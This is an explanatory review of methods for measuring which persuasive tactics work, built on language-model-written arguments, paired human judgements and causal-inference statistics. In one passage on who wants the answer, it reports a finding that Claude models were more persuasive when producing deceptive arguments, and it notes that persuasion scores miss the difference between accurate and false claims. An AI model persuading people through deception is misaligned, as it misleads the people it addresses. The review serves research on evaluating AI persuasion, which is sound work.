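# Finding out which persuasive tactics work, using arguments written by language models and human judgements

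## What the method tries to find out

Researchers who study persuasive tactics want to know which features of an argument make people more likely to accept its conclusion. One way to find out is to collect many short arguments on an issue, ask people which ones persuade them, and use statistics to relate their answers to features that many of the arguments share, such as citing an expert or telling a story. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models (systems such as GPT-4 that produce text in reply to an instruction) to write the arguments. The work spans political science, psychology and computational linguistics.

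Two arguments for a tax on sugar show why the question is hard. The first is that Public Health England, then a government health agency, expects higher prices on sugary products to reduce sugar consumption. The second is that "Big sugar has its hand on the throat of the Government" and determines its policy. Both are among the 336 arguments that Blumenau and Lauderdale wrote or adapted from British parliamentary debates for *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (2021). Suppose that most people who read both find the first more persuasive.

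The result does not show that citing experts works, because the texts differ in much more than the citation. The Public Health England argument contains a prediction about what higher prices would do, while the Big Sugar argument contains an accusation and mentions no effect. Readers may have liked the prediction and paid no attention to its source. Length is an unlikely explanation, since the texts have 20 and 19 words. A single contest also cannot show whether the citation was strong or the metaphor was weak, because either would produce the same choice. Even if the citation did decide the matter, citing another expert body on another issue might have no effect. Calling an argument persuasive is also different from changing one's mind about the tax.

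### The five steps

To get from single contests to a claim about a tactic, researchers work with many arguments at once.

1. **Write.** The researcher assembles an argument pool, the full set of arguments that people in the study will see, usually by instructing a language model to produce many versions.
2. **Judge.** People read arguments from the pool, often two at a time, and choose the more persuasive one.
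3. **Estimate strengths.** A statistical model, most often the Bradley–Terry model, turns the wins and losses into one number per argument, its argument strength.
4. **Identify tactics.** The researcher records which tactics each argument contains, working from a prepared list or with an algorithm that finds recurring features, and relates them to the strengths.
5. **Test.** New people read new arguments with and without the tactic, to check that the difference holds outside the original pool.

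### Terms

A *tactic* is a feature that arguments on different subjects can share, such as citing an expert or attacking an opponent's motives. A *theme* is what an argument is about, such as health or cost. The Public Health England argument uses the tactic of citing experts on the theme of health; an economic institute's estimate of the tax revenue would use the same tactic on the theme of cost. Findings about themes tend to apply only to the issue studied, since childhood obesity is irrelevant to a debate about railways. The same statistics can be used to study either tactics or themes. In *AutoPersuade*, Saenger, Hinck and colleagues (2024) looked for persuasive content in one setting, not for rhetorical strategies that work across settings.

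*Judged persuasiveness* is how persuasive people say an argument is. *Attitude change* is how much an argument changes people's stated position, measured against a control group or their own earlier answers. Judgements are convenient because one person can compare several pairs of arguments in a few minutes, but Blumenau and Lauderdale point out that people tend to overestimate how far political messages move them. An argument can also seem persuasive without being well reasoned. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) ranked 22 debaters, nine of them language-model configurations. The models took the top nine places for subjective persuasiveness, but humans took six of the top ten places for logical persuasiveness, including first.

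A claim that a tactic works is a claim about a *causal effect*. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definition. Each person *i* has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), the response if that person receives the treatment, and Yᵢ(0), the response if not. The causal effect is the difference, Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either receives the treatment or does not, so researchers estimate its average over many people. They can do this through *random assignment*. If chance alone decides who reads what, the groups differ only by accident in age, politics or mood, and the difference between their average responses estimates the average effect. The estimate also requires that each person's response not depend on which texts other people receive.

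Researchers can assign whole texts to readers at random, but a tactic is only part of a text. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, use the term *latent treatment* for such a feature, which a researcher can change only by changing the text around it. To study one, a researcher needs a rule that labels each text 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Egami and colleagues give the example of political candidates' biographies, which a researcher might reduce to whether the candidate is a lawyer, either by reading them or by searching for words such as "attorney" and "law school". Voters still read the rest of the biography, which the rule ignores. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compare two biographies from an earlier experiment, only one of which describes a military background. The candidates also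 differ in education, marital status and family structure, and the biographies differ in length and detail. Assigning voters to the biographies at random would not remove these differences.

Researchers usually want to know a tactic's *average marginal component effect*, which is the average change in the outcome when that feature changes and the other features vary as they do in the pool. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced the measure because ordinary survey experiments could not show which component of a complex treatment mattered. In an invented example, each respondent reads one argument for the sugar tax and then states a position on the tax. The only other feature that matters is whether the argument names a concrete benefit. The table gives the share of readers who support the tax.

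| | Cites an expert | Cites no expert |
|---|---|---|
| Names a benefit | 60% | 52% |
| Names no benefit | 47% | 45% |

Citing an expert adds 8 points when the argument names a benefit and 2 points when it does not. If half the pool names a benefit, the average marginal component effect is ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5 points. In general, with *b* standing for the other features of a text, it is the sum over all *b* of {E[Y(1, *b*)] − E[Y(0, *b*)]} × Pr(*b*), where E means the average over people. (For a single tactic Fong and Grimmer call this the average treatment effect, and keep the longer name for studies of several tactics at once.)

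Now suppose that half the arguments cite an expert, and that 80% of those name a benefit, compared with 20% of the rest. Average support is then 57.4% among readers of arguments that cite an expert and 46.4% among readers of arguments that don't. This difference of 11 points is more than twice the effect of the citation, because the arguments that cite an expert are also more likely to name a benefit. The correct figure is 5 points in this pool, where half the arguments name a benefit, but it would be 6.8 points in a pool where 80% did.

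Real texts have far more than two relevant features, and researchers cannot list them all. Many studies therefore represent each text by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) compared arguments built on different kinds of social appeal and used embeddings to examine its baseline arguments. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the baseline arguments had an average similarity of 0.95 to arguments that conveyed knowledge and 0.60 to 0.77 to the other kinds of argument. The baseline was therefore a poor stand-in for an argument without the knowledge appeal.

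### Selecting, predicting and explaining

People who study persuasive arguments may want to know which argument is best, whether a model can predict which arguments will do well, or which features make arguments persuasive. These questions need different evidence, but reports of results often fail to distinguish between them.

In an A/B test, a campaign shows one message to a random half of its audience and another to the other half, then keeps the one that performs better. Saenger and colleagues observe that such tests are good at finding the best message in an existing set but give little insight into what makes it compelling. A campaign could get closer to an explanation by testing the same message with and without the expert's name. This would measure the name's effect in that one message, but to apply the result elsewhere, the campaign would have to assume that the effect doesn't depend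 on the rest of the wording.

Prediction requires only a regularity in the data. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) had language models rewrite short texts to sound more or less persuasive, then asked people which text in each pair used more persuasive language. They trained a model on 2,697 such pairs to score new ones. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) found that language models not trained in this way matched people at distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones. But a model can predict well from a feature that does not itself persuade people. If arguments that cite experts also tend to name benefits, a model can predict winners from the citations even when only the benefits persuade. Its forecasts will fail for arguments that cite an expert but name no benefit.

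Looking inside the predictor has limited use. *Persuasion Index* (2026) notes that existing techniques can identify the words or features that influenced one particular model, but do not provide a stable vocabulary for comparing persuasive language across datasets. A model may also rely on cues that matter less to people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), language models judging replies in online debates gave more weight to credibility and less to emotion than people did. For one combination of strategies that included an appeal to credibility, the persuasion rate was 42.86% for humans and averaged 49.08% for the models.

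Explaining what makes arguments persuasive does not guarantee finding the most persuasive one, because a tactic that adds a few points on average is a weak guide to the single best text in a large pool. Saenger and colleagues found their method better at explaining persuasiveness than at finding the best argument.

### How the method developed

The oldest work on the subject consists of lists. In the fourth century BCE, Aristotle distinguished appeals to the speaker's credibility (*ethos*), to reasoning (*logos*) and to emotion (*pathos*). The *Rhetorica ad Herennium*, a Roman handbook of about 80 BCE, catalogued figures of speech. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, describes modern lists such as the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles, which include authority, scarcity and the tendency to follow what others do. It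 also describes a taxonomy of 40 techniques, some of them unethical, that other researchers drew up in 2024 for work on language models.

Twentieth-century experiments added measurement. Carl Hovland's group at Yale, whose best-known book appeared in 1953, isolated one variable at a time and controlled for the rest. Kock, Jørgensen and Rørbech (1998) argued that results from such controlled settings transfer poorly to real political communication, where countless variables are at play. In the 1980s, communication researchers disagreed about how many messages an experiment needed. Jackson and Jacobs proposed in 1983 that each study use several messages and treat them as a random sample. Morley later proposed testing one message per study and combining the studies afterwards. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* defended using several messages per study as more dependable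 and more efficient. Political scientists mostly kept using single texts. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text treatments, published in two leading journals between 2015 and 2019, and found that 97% of the survey experiments in them used one text per condition.

In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion for others to dispute and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The researchers paired similar replies to the same post, only one of which had earned a delta, and tried to predict which one had. Predictions based on how a reply's wording related to the original post were right in 65.1% of cases, compared with 59.6% for a baseline that used only the words of the reply. The researchers made no causal claims about these patterns. Habernal and Gurevych (2016) asked crowdworkers for the reasons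 that made an argument strong or weak, as described in *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018). In *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, Fong and Grimmer (2016) proposed an experimental design for discovering relevant features in a collection of texts and estimating their effects, without researchers having to name the features in advance.

Designs with many texts used to be impractical because someone had to write them all. Blumenau and Lauderdale considered including personal stories among their tactics but found it too difficult to write one for every issue. Language models largely removed this obstacle. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* had a model write arguments of several types and ranked the types by human comparisons, with knowledge first. A year later, Saenger and colleagues built a pool with 1,309 arguments on veganism alone. The writing is good enough for the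 purpose, since the most common finding in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, is that model-written and human messages persuade about equally well. Bundled features remain a problem. Imai and Nakamura warn that a model learns which concepts occur together in real texts, so an instruction to change one concept may change others too.

### Who wants the answer

Some social scientists study which tactics work because of a long-standing worry about democracy. Blumenau and Lauderdale suggest that political rhetoric may help voters deliberate if they respond to expert evidence and statements of cost, but that there is more reason for concern if they respond to bombast with little information. Campaigners have a more practical interest. A health agency, political party or advertiser that knew which tactics worked could write its next message without testing every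 draft. Bozdag and colleagues cite estimates that activities related to persuasion account for nearly a quarter of US economic output.

Researchers who assess AI systems want to know whether these systems could manipulate people, and by what means. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), for example, has a language model rate how effective whole persuasive conversations are, from 1 to 5. This score does not distinguish a system that persuades with accurate evidence from one that persuades with false claims. The difference matters because Bozdag and colleagues report a finding that Anthropic's Claude models were more persuasive when they generated deceptive arguments. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) counted persuasive techniques and found at least one in 99.96% of 7,657 model replies, against 63.4% of 372 human ones, but a technique that appears in nearly every reply may still have no effect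 on the reader. Large experiments on conversations between people and AI systems have since begun to measure those effects directly.

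## Writing the arguments with a language model

To estimate a tactic's effect, a study needs enough arguments that use the tactic and enough comparable arguments that don't. Language models can write hundreds of arguments in minutes, so the hard part is now deciding what to ask for and which arguments to keep.

### Four ways to build a pool

Researchers can have a model write arguments freely, paraphrase human-written arguments, write arguments that use a named tactic, or rewrite an existing argument to add or remove a tactic. The table gives an invented example of each. The paraphrase and the rewrite start from this version of the Public Health England argument: "Public Health England expects that higher prices on sugary products would reduce the amount of sugar people eat."

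| Method | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation | Write a short argument for a sugar tax. | A sugar tax would cut childhood obesity, ease the pressure on hospitals and raise money for schools. |
| Paraphrase | Restate this argument without changing its meaning. | According to Public Health England, people would eat less sugar if sugary products cost more. |
| Named tactic | Write a short argument for a sugar tax that cites an expert. | Dentists who treat young children support a sugar tax because it would prevent tooth decay. |
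| Rewrite | Remove the expert and change nothing else. | Higher prices on sugary products would reduce the amount of sugar people eat. |

Free generation is the simplest method and shows what a model writes by default, but it gives researchers no control over the proportions of themes and tactics. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, using a collection of about 65,000 texts in six languages. For free generation, they gave a model a one-sentence summary of a persuasive human text and asked for a short text containing persuasion. The four language models that had written the collection then tried to tell persuasive texts from neutral ones. On the English texts, their detection score was on average 9.75% higher for the freely generated texts than for the human originals. The researchers suspect that models overdo the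 explicit signs of persuasion when nothing constrains them. A set of freely generated arguments may therefore contain few examples of subtle persuasion.

Paraphrasing keeps the content of human arguments, including tactics that a model would rarely use unprompted. In the same comparison, paraphrases were almost as easy to detect as the originals. But a paraphrase also keeps whatever accompanied the tactic, so if the human arguments that cite experts tend to name benefits, their paraphrases will too. Some pools combine methods. For example, GPT-4 produced most of the 1,309 arguments of Saenger and colleagues by condensing and re-expanding 93 existing ones.

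Prompting for a named tactic is the most direct way to get enough examples of a rare one, but the model may also add content that often accompanies the tactic. In the table, asking for an expert produced arguments that cited dentists, which introduced the theme of tooth decay. Researchers can limit this by also specifying the theme in the prompt. Six arguments for each tactic on each of four themes would give 24 arguments per tactic, with the same mix of themes for every tactic.

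Rewriting an argument comes closest to changing only its tactic, because both versions share a theme and most of their wording. But the rewrite in the table is shorter than the original, at 13 words instead of 18, and an expectation in the original has become a statement of fact. A reader might therefore have preferred the rewrite because it sounds more confident, not because of its tactic.

### How many texts each tactic needs

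*What's at stake in political messaging?*, a thesis that draws on large randomised survey experiments, found that one campaign message may be many times more effective than another with the same goal. The effect of one argument that cites an expert is therefore a poor guide to how well such arguments work in general.

Suppose the strengths of arguments using one tactic have a standard deviation of 0.3. On the logarithmic scale that many studies use for argument strength, an argument that is 0.3 stronger than its opponent wins about 57% of the time. If a researcher tests one argument chosen at random, its strength estimates the tactic's average with a standard error of 0.3. With *n* independently written arguments, the standard error of their average strength is 0.3/√*n*, so 24 arguments reduce it to about 0.06.

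Adding readers cannot replace adding arguments. Each argument's measured strength is an estimate, with an error *s* that shrinks as more people judge the argument. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the tactic's average is √((0.3² + *s*²)/*n*). With 24 arguments and *s* = 0.4, it is about 0.10. More readers would bring it down towards 0.06 but no further. With only one argument, the standard error would still be 0.3 even with a million readers. For this reason, *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* argues for treating the messages in an experiment as a sample from a larger population.

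The aim is usually to compare tactics, and errors in both tactics' averages add to the error in the difference between them. If 24 arguments cite an expert and 24 unrelated ones tell a story, the difference between their average strengths has an error of about 0.09, even if each argument's strength is measured perfectly. Rewriting each argument to use the other tactic can reduce this error. If the strengths of the two versions correlate at 0.8, the error of the average difference across 24 pairs falls to about 0.04, because whatever the versions share cancels out.

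The formula assumes the texts are independent, but texts from one model often are not. Suppose the 24 arguments are six rewordings of each of four arguments, and rewordings of the same argument correlate at 0.8 in strength. They then carry as much information as 24/(1 + 5 × 0.8) = 4.8 independent arguments, and the error is about 0.14 instead of 0.06. Adding more texts also doesn't correct a fault they all share. If a model always cites experts clumsily, a larger pool only gives a more precise estimate of the effect of clumsy citations.

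### Checking the pool

Finding mistakes in the pool is much less expensive before people have read it. The most basic check is whether each text contains the tactic it should contain. Imai and Nakamura point out that human coders may have to read the texts to check this, unless the researcher is willing to assume that the model followed its instructions. *Persuasion Index* offers an automatic alternative, which uses word lists and fixed rules to measure 55 features of a text. For many features, the score is 1 − e^(−0.5*r*), where *r* is the number of matches per 100 words or punctuation marks. Two matches per 100 give a score of 0.63. In a 20-word argument, a single match is five per 100 and gives a score of 0.92, so for short texts the score shows little more than whether the feature is present. The index can detect that an argument attributes a claim to a source, but not whether the source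 exists.

Researchers also need to check that the comparison texts lack the tactic, because models seem to be worse at removing a feature than at adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), one model rewrote texts to add or remove a feature, and another graded the results from 1 to 10. Plain rewriting scored 9.38 for adding and 7.97 for removing. A more elaborate procedure, called evidence-guided rewriting, raised the removal score to 9.32.

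Such failures make a tactic look weaker than it is. Suppose citing an expert adds 5 points of support, but 10% of the arguments meant to cite an expert don't, and 20% of the comparison arguments do. Then 90% of the first group and 20% of the second cite an expert, so the expected difference in support is 70% of 5 points, or 3.5 points.

Length needs checking because it varies with how the arguments are written. In Modzelewski and colleagues' collection, the human texts averaged 72 words, the freely generated texts 65, the paraphrases 79 and the rewrites meant to intensify persuasion 87. A study that took its emotional arguments from intensified rewrites and its plain ones from free generation would be comparing long texts with short ones. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) shows how to automate such a check. It accepted a rewrite only if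 its word count was between 0.75 and 1.30 times that of the original and it passed other tests, such as whether the text had changed at all. A separate model then judged each rewrite, and the editing model could report that a change was infeasible. The sugar-tax rewrite would fail the length test because its 13 words are only 0.72 times the original's 18.

A language model can change a text's facts when it changes the style. Two annotators read 400 English texts from Modzelewski and colleagues' collection and checked whether each was faithful to the facts of its source, persuasive, and in line with its instruction. Both annotators approved 88.2% of the texts on all three criteria and 97.69% on the criteria about persuasion alone, so most failures concerned facts, usually minor ones. Even small factual changes matter in a study of tactics if they occur more often on one side of the comparison.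 For example, if a model invents a statistic whenever it cites an expert, the study cannot separate the effect of the citation from the effect of the statistic.

Researchers can most easily keep fluency comparable by having the same model write both groups of texts. Otherwise, a polished argument from a model may be more persuasive than a rough one from a forum for reasons unrelated to tactics. To find near-duplicates, researchers can compute the similarity between the embeddings of each pair of texts and read the most similar pairs. They should delete accidental repetitions but keep pairs that are meant to be nearly identical, as in a rewriting study.

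### What a rewrite changes besides the tactic

A language model may change other features of a text even when told not to. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) raises this doubt about its own rewrites and recommends having people check such texts. Broader instructions leave more room for side effects. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked language models to improve argumentative texts and measured the changes. The models shortened the longer texts by about 5% to 37% on average but lengthened very short arguments by about 40%. They also used longer words, merged sentences, and made the tone of the English texts more negative. Arguments in persuasion studies are often very short, so asking a model to make them "more persuasive" may mostly make them longer.

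Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a remedy, which is to rewrite each text twice. They developed it for reward models, which score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human preferences. In one test they took film reviews and studied a feature that should have no effect on the score, whether the review begins with a vowel. They then misspelt words in the reviews that did begin with one. When GPT-4o rewrote a review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, which nobody had asked it to do. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and its versions received these scores:

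| Version | Begins with a vowel | Misspelt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, because GPT-4o corrected the spelling in both. As the researchers misspelt more words, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

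The same procedure applies to any tactic. Let R(*y*) be the score of text *y*, and let Re(*y*, 1) and Re(*y*, 0) be versions of *y* rewritten to have or to lack the tactic. For an original that has the tactic, the estimated effect is R(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − R(Re(*y*, 0)). For an original that lacks it, the estimate is R(Re(*y*, 1)) − R(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)). The average of these estimates over all texts is the estimated effect of the tactic. Rewriting is cheap enough to make this practical, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 reviews.

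The side effects cancel if two assumptions hold. The first is that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unrequested change, on average, when it adds a tactic as when it removes one. The second is that these changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the tactic. The grades in *RewardExplainer* give some reason to doubt the first, since a model that is worse at removing features may also make different mistakes when it removes them. The second could fail with human readers if, for example, smoother prose helped an expert's forecast more than a personal story, which people may expect to sound rough. Reber and colleagues tested their method on reward models and a classifier that detects positive or negative tone, so its accuracy with people's judgements of arguments has yet to be shown.

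Double rewriting corrects for the rewriter's habits, but not for features that naturally accompany a tactic. If a model removes Public Health England from the sugar-tax argument and then puts an expert back, both versions will have the model's polish, but the one with the expert will still be longer.

A simpler safeguard is to measure what rewording does on its own. *Compared to What?* (2026), which concerns tests of language models, recommends checking whether a targeted edit has a larger effect than a harmless change of wording. In a persuasion study, a paraphrase that keeps the tactic could serve as this baseline. Another option is to correct the imbalance when choosing which texts to show. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) illustrates this with 21,630 social media comments, some profane. A model wrote a clean counterpart for each profane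 comment. The method then adjusted how often the experiment would show each text, to reduce the other differences the model had introduced.

### How model-written arguments differ from human ones

A pool of arguments that passes every check may still cover only a small part of how people argue. In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) gave 13,498 posts from ChangeMyView to three language models and asked each for a counter-argument. For every post, they compared the models' replies with the human replies that had the most and the fewest votes. Automatic classifiers scored each reply from 0 to 1 on features of argument quality. The models' replies were closer to textbook arguments than the human replies were, with more justification, more explicit respect and less negative emotion. They also scored 0.35 lower on references to other people in the discussion and asked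 for reasons less often.

Replies by different models to the same post also resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the quality features. The correlation between model and human replies was 0.25 for the most popular human replies and 0.20 for the least popular. Adding a second model to a pool of arguments may therefore add less variety than adding human writers. But human and model replies differed enough that a simple classifier could tell them apart with more than 99% accuracy. If most of the emotional arguments in a mixed pool come from people, it will be hard to separate the effect of emotion from the effects of other features of human writing.

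Studies differ on some of these comparisons. Dönmez and colleagues found a less varied vocabulary in the models' replies, whereas Modzelewski and colleagues found more varied words and less repetition in model-written texts. Length may explain part of the disagreement, because longer texts repeat more words. Modzelewski and colleagues compared texts of similar average length, while the replies in the study by Dönmez and colleagues could run to 600 tokens, or several hundred words. Results on emotion also differ. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farre (2024) found more complex sentences and more moral language in model-written arguments, but no significant difference in emotional content.

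Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, examined social signals in arguments, such as conveying knowledge, expressing trust or pointing out similarity. They used ChangeMyView again, this time with human replies that had earned a delta for changing someone's view. These replies had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity than other human replies. The models' replies had 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge and 39% lower odds of expressing similarity than the successful human replies. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective".

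Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers 100 pairs of replies, each with one by a human and one by GPT-3.5, and asked which was more likely to change the original poster's view. The majority chose GPT-3.5's reply in 83% of the pairs. However, the crowdworkers were guessing how someone else would react, and every human reply had in fact changed the original poster's view. The researchers also did not match the replies for length. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared human and language-model arguments directly and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness (0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09), although results varied considerably between studies. Since human arguments seem to persuade about as well on average, the reason to include them in a pool is their range.

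Both ChangeMyView comparisons used a single prompt with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are models from 2023. *Spontaneous Persuasion* covers newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in simulated conversations where nobody had asked them to persuade. It compares their replies with popular Reddit comments on the same questions, checking both for 40 persuasive techniques. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human ones. The human comments more often contained appeals to negative emotion (by 10.3 percentage points) and testimony from non-experts (by 7.8 points). When told to be persuasive, the models used their most common techniques even more, and the share of replies with an appeal to logic rose to 77.4%. Asking a model for persuasive arguments is therefore unlikely to produce a wide range of tactics.

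Five of the 40 techniques never appeared in the models' unprompted replies, and threats appeared only in the human replies. Researchers cannot measure the effect of a tactic that the model never uses, however many people judge the arguments. Rare tactics are almost as difficult to measure. If 1% of a pool of 300 arguments use personal testimony, the researcher has three examples, and with the standard deviation of 0.3 from earlier, the error for that tactic is at least 0.17. When a tactic appears in nearly every argument, as expressions of trust did, too few arguments lack it to allow a comparison. To study such tactics, researchers have to request them by name, remove them by rewriting, or take examples from human writers. A model has no life to draw on, so it can only invent personal testimony or retell someone else's.

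## Asking people which arguments persuade them

Researchers can ask people to choose between two arguments, rate one, say where they stand on the issue, or take an action such as signing a petition. Choices and ratings are cheap to collect, but they measure only how persuasive people think an argument is.

### Five measures and their costs

The table lists the measures in order, from the furthest from real persuasion to the closest. Each number of people gives a study an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference at the 5% significance level. SD is standard deviation.

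| Measure | Example | People needed | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired choice | Which of these arguments for a sugar tax is more persuasive? | 20 people making ten choices each, if one argument wins 60% of the time | People may choose the better-written text |
| Rating | How persuasive is this argument, from 1 to 7? | 200 people who rate both arguments, if the ratings differ by 0.2 SD | People favour their own side and use the scale differently |
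| Attitude before and after | Do you support a sugar tax? (asked twice) | 310 per argument, for a shift of 0.1 SD | Answers drift, and people guess the purpose |
| Attitude with a control group | Do you support a sugar tax? (asked of readers and non-readers) | 1,570 per group, for a difference of 0.1 SD | Readers may still guess the purpose |
| Behaviour | Will you sign this petition? | 3,840 per group, if the share who sign rises from 10% to 12% | The action may reflect convenience or money |

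The figure for ratings assumes that a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, and the figure for before-and-after answers assumes a correlation of 0.8.

When people choose the more persuasive of two arguments, they don't have to decide what a rating of 5 out of 7 means. But their choice only ranks the two arguments, so the one they choose may still not persuade anyone.

People can also rate a single argument, and health campaigns often use such ratings to screen drafts. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes a procedure in which each person rates a random set of messages in random order, so that researchers can rank a large pool quickly. Its inventors meant it to complement slower tests with control groups. If each person rates several arguments, researchers can subtract that person's average to correct for differences in how generously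 people rate.

Asking people for their attitudes before and after they read an argument requires fewer participants, because each person serves as their own comparison. But people who carelessly ticked an extreme answer the first time tend to move back towards the middle whatever they read. Others repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

A control group accounts for drift, because its members drift too. This requires a larger sample, but researchers can reduce the number by also asking everyone's attitude beforehand. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first cuts the requirement from 1,570 people per group to about 565. Comparing two arguments takes more people, because both probably have some effect and the difference between them is smaller. A study would need about 6,280 people per argument to detect a difference of 0.05 SD without using the earlier answers. Researchers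 rarely aim for such precision. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* calculated that its trial of five versions of a video about eating less sugar needed 769 people per group. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people, or about 800 people per advertisement.

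At 1,570 people per argument, a pool of 300 arguments would need 471,000 readers. A study of tactics needs far fewer, because it has to measure the average effect of each tactic precisely, not the effect of each argument. If 24 arguments cite an expert, 65 readers for each give 1,560 readers for the tactic. Differences between the 24 arguments add some error, but measuring attitude change with this many readers is still realistic.

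Measuring behaviour as well as attitudes may add little when comparing how well messages work. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of the versions was very similar for all three outcomes. Attitudes measured against a control group are therefore a reasonable standard for judging the cheaper measures.

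### Whether ratings predict persuasion

People may call an argument persuasive because they already agree with it, because it is well written, or because they expect it to sway others. Some questionnaires ask respondents to predict a text's effect on other people. For example, the scale in *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance* asks whether inactive people of the respondent's age would become more active after reading a text, and whether the text would help convince friends and family. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* found that ratings combine a general judgement of a message's impact with judgements of its particular qualities.

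In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages for which studies had measured both ratings and actual effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of comparisons, a figure called the *hit rate*. Tossing a coin would give 50%. The 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and O'Keefe reported no significant difference from chance. Across 35 studies that allowed the calculation, the average rank correlation between ratings and effects was −0.05, effectively zero.

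A campaign that chose its messages using a measure with a true hit rate of 50% would do no better than one that chose at random. But a measured hit rate near 50% can also arise when the ratings are informative and the experiments are noisy. Suppose one argument really moves attitudes 0.05 SD more than another, and 200 people read each. The difference between the groups then has a standard error of 0.1, so the better argument comes out ahead in only 69% of such experiments. If the better argument also got the higher rating 71% of the time, and the errors were independent, the ratings and the experiment would agree in 0.71 × 0.69 + 0.29 × 0.31 = 58% of cases.

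Differences this small are plausible. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 message variations, such as whether to tell a story, and found small average effects. O'Keefe's 58% therefore does not prove that ratings are useless, but it means anyone who relies on them needs separate evidence that they work.

Defenders of ratings have often pointed to a different statistic. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed responses to frightening health messages and concluded that ratings influence attitudes, not the reverse. O'Keefe replied that these correlations compare people, whereas someone choosing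 a message needs to compare messages. An invented example with six readers shows the difference:

| | Ratings | Support for the tax afterwards | Average rating | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 9, 7, 5 | 8, 6, 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Argument B | 8, 6, 4 | 9, 7, 5 | 6 | 7 |

Across the six readers, ratings and support correlate at 0.83. But a researcher who chose the argument with the higher ratings would choose argument A, even though argument B leaves its readers more supportive.

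O'Keefe suggested that ratings may reflect the readers more than the messages. Someone who is about to quit smoking may find every anti-smoking advertisement convincing, and then quit for reasons unrelated to the advertisements. In several studies, non-smokers rated such messages as more effective than smokers did. Similarly, supporters of a sugar tax would rate arguments for it highly and report high support afterwards even if the arguments had no effect.

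The dispute has continued. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* uses ratings and defends them by citing a randomised trial reported in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024). In that trial, viewers who rated vaping-prevention advertisements higher at the start tended to be less susceptible to vaping much later. This answers O'Keefe only if the advertisements that were rated higher were also followed by lower susceptibility than the others. The evidence on vaping is also mixed, since *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs, Perceived Harms* found no association between ratings and intentions to vape.

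In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated many short messages about COVID-19, and several scored higher than a standard public health message. The researchers used the ratings to choose four messages, then tested them on new people. All four increased intentions to follow COVID-19 guidelines compared with no message, but across three studies none consistently beat the standard message.

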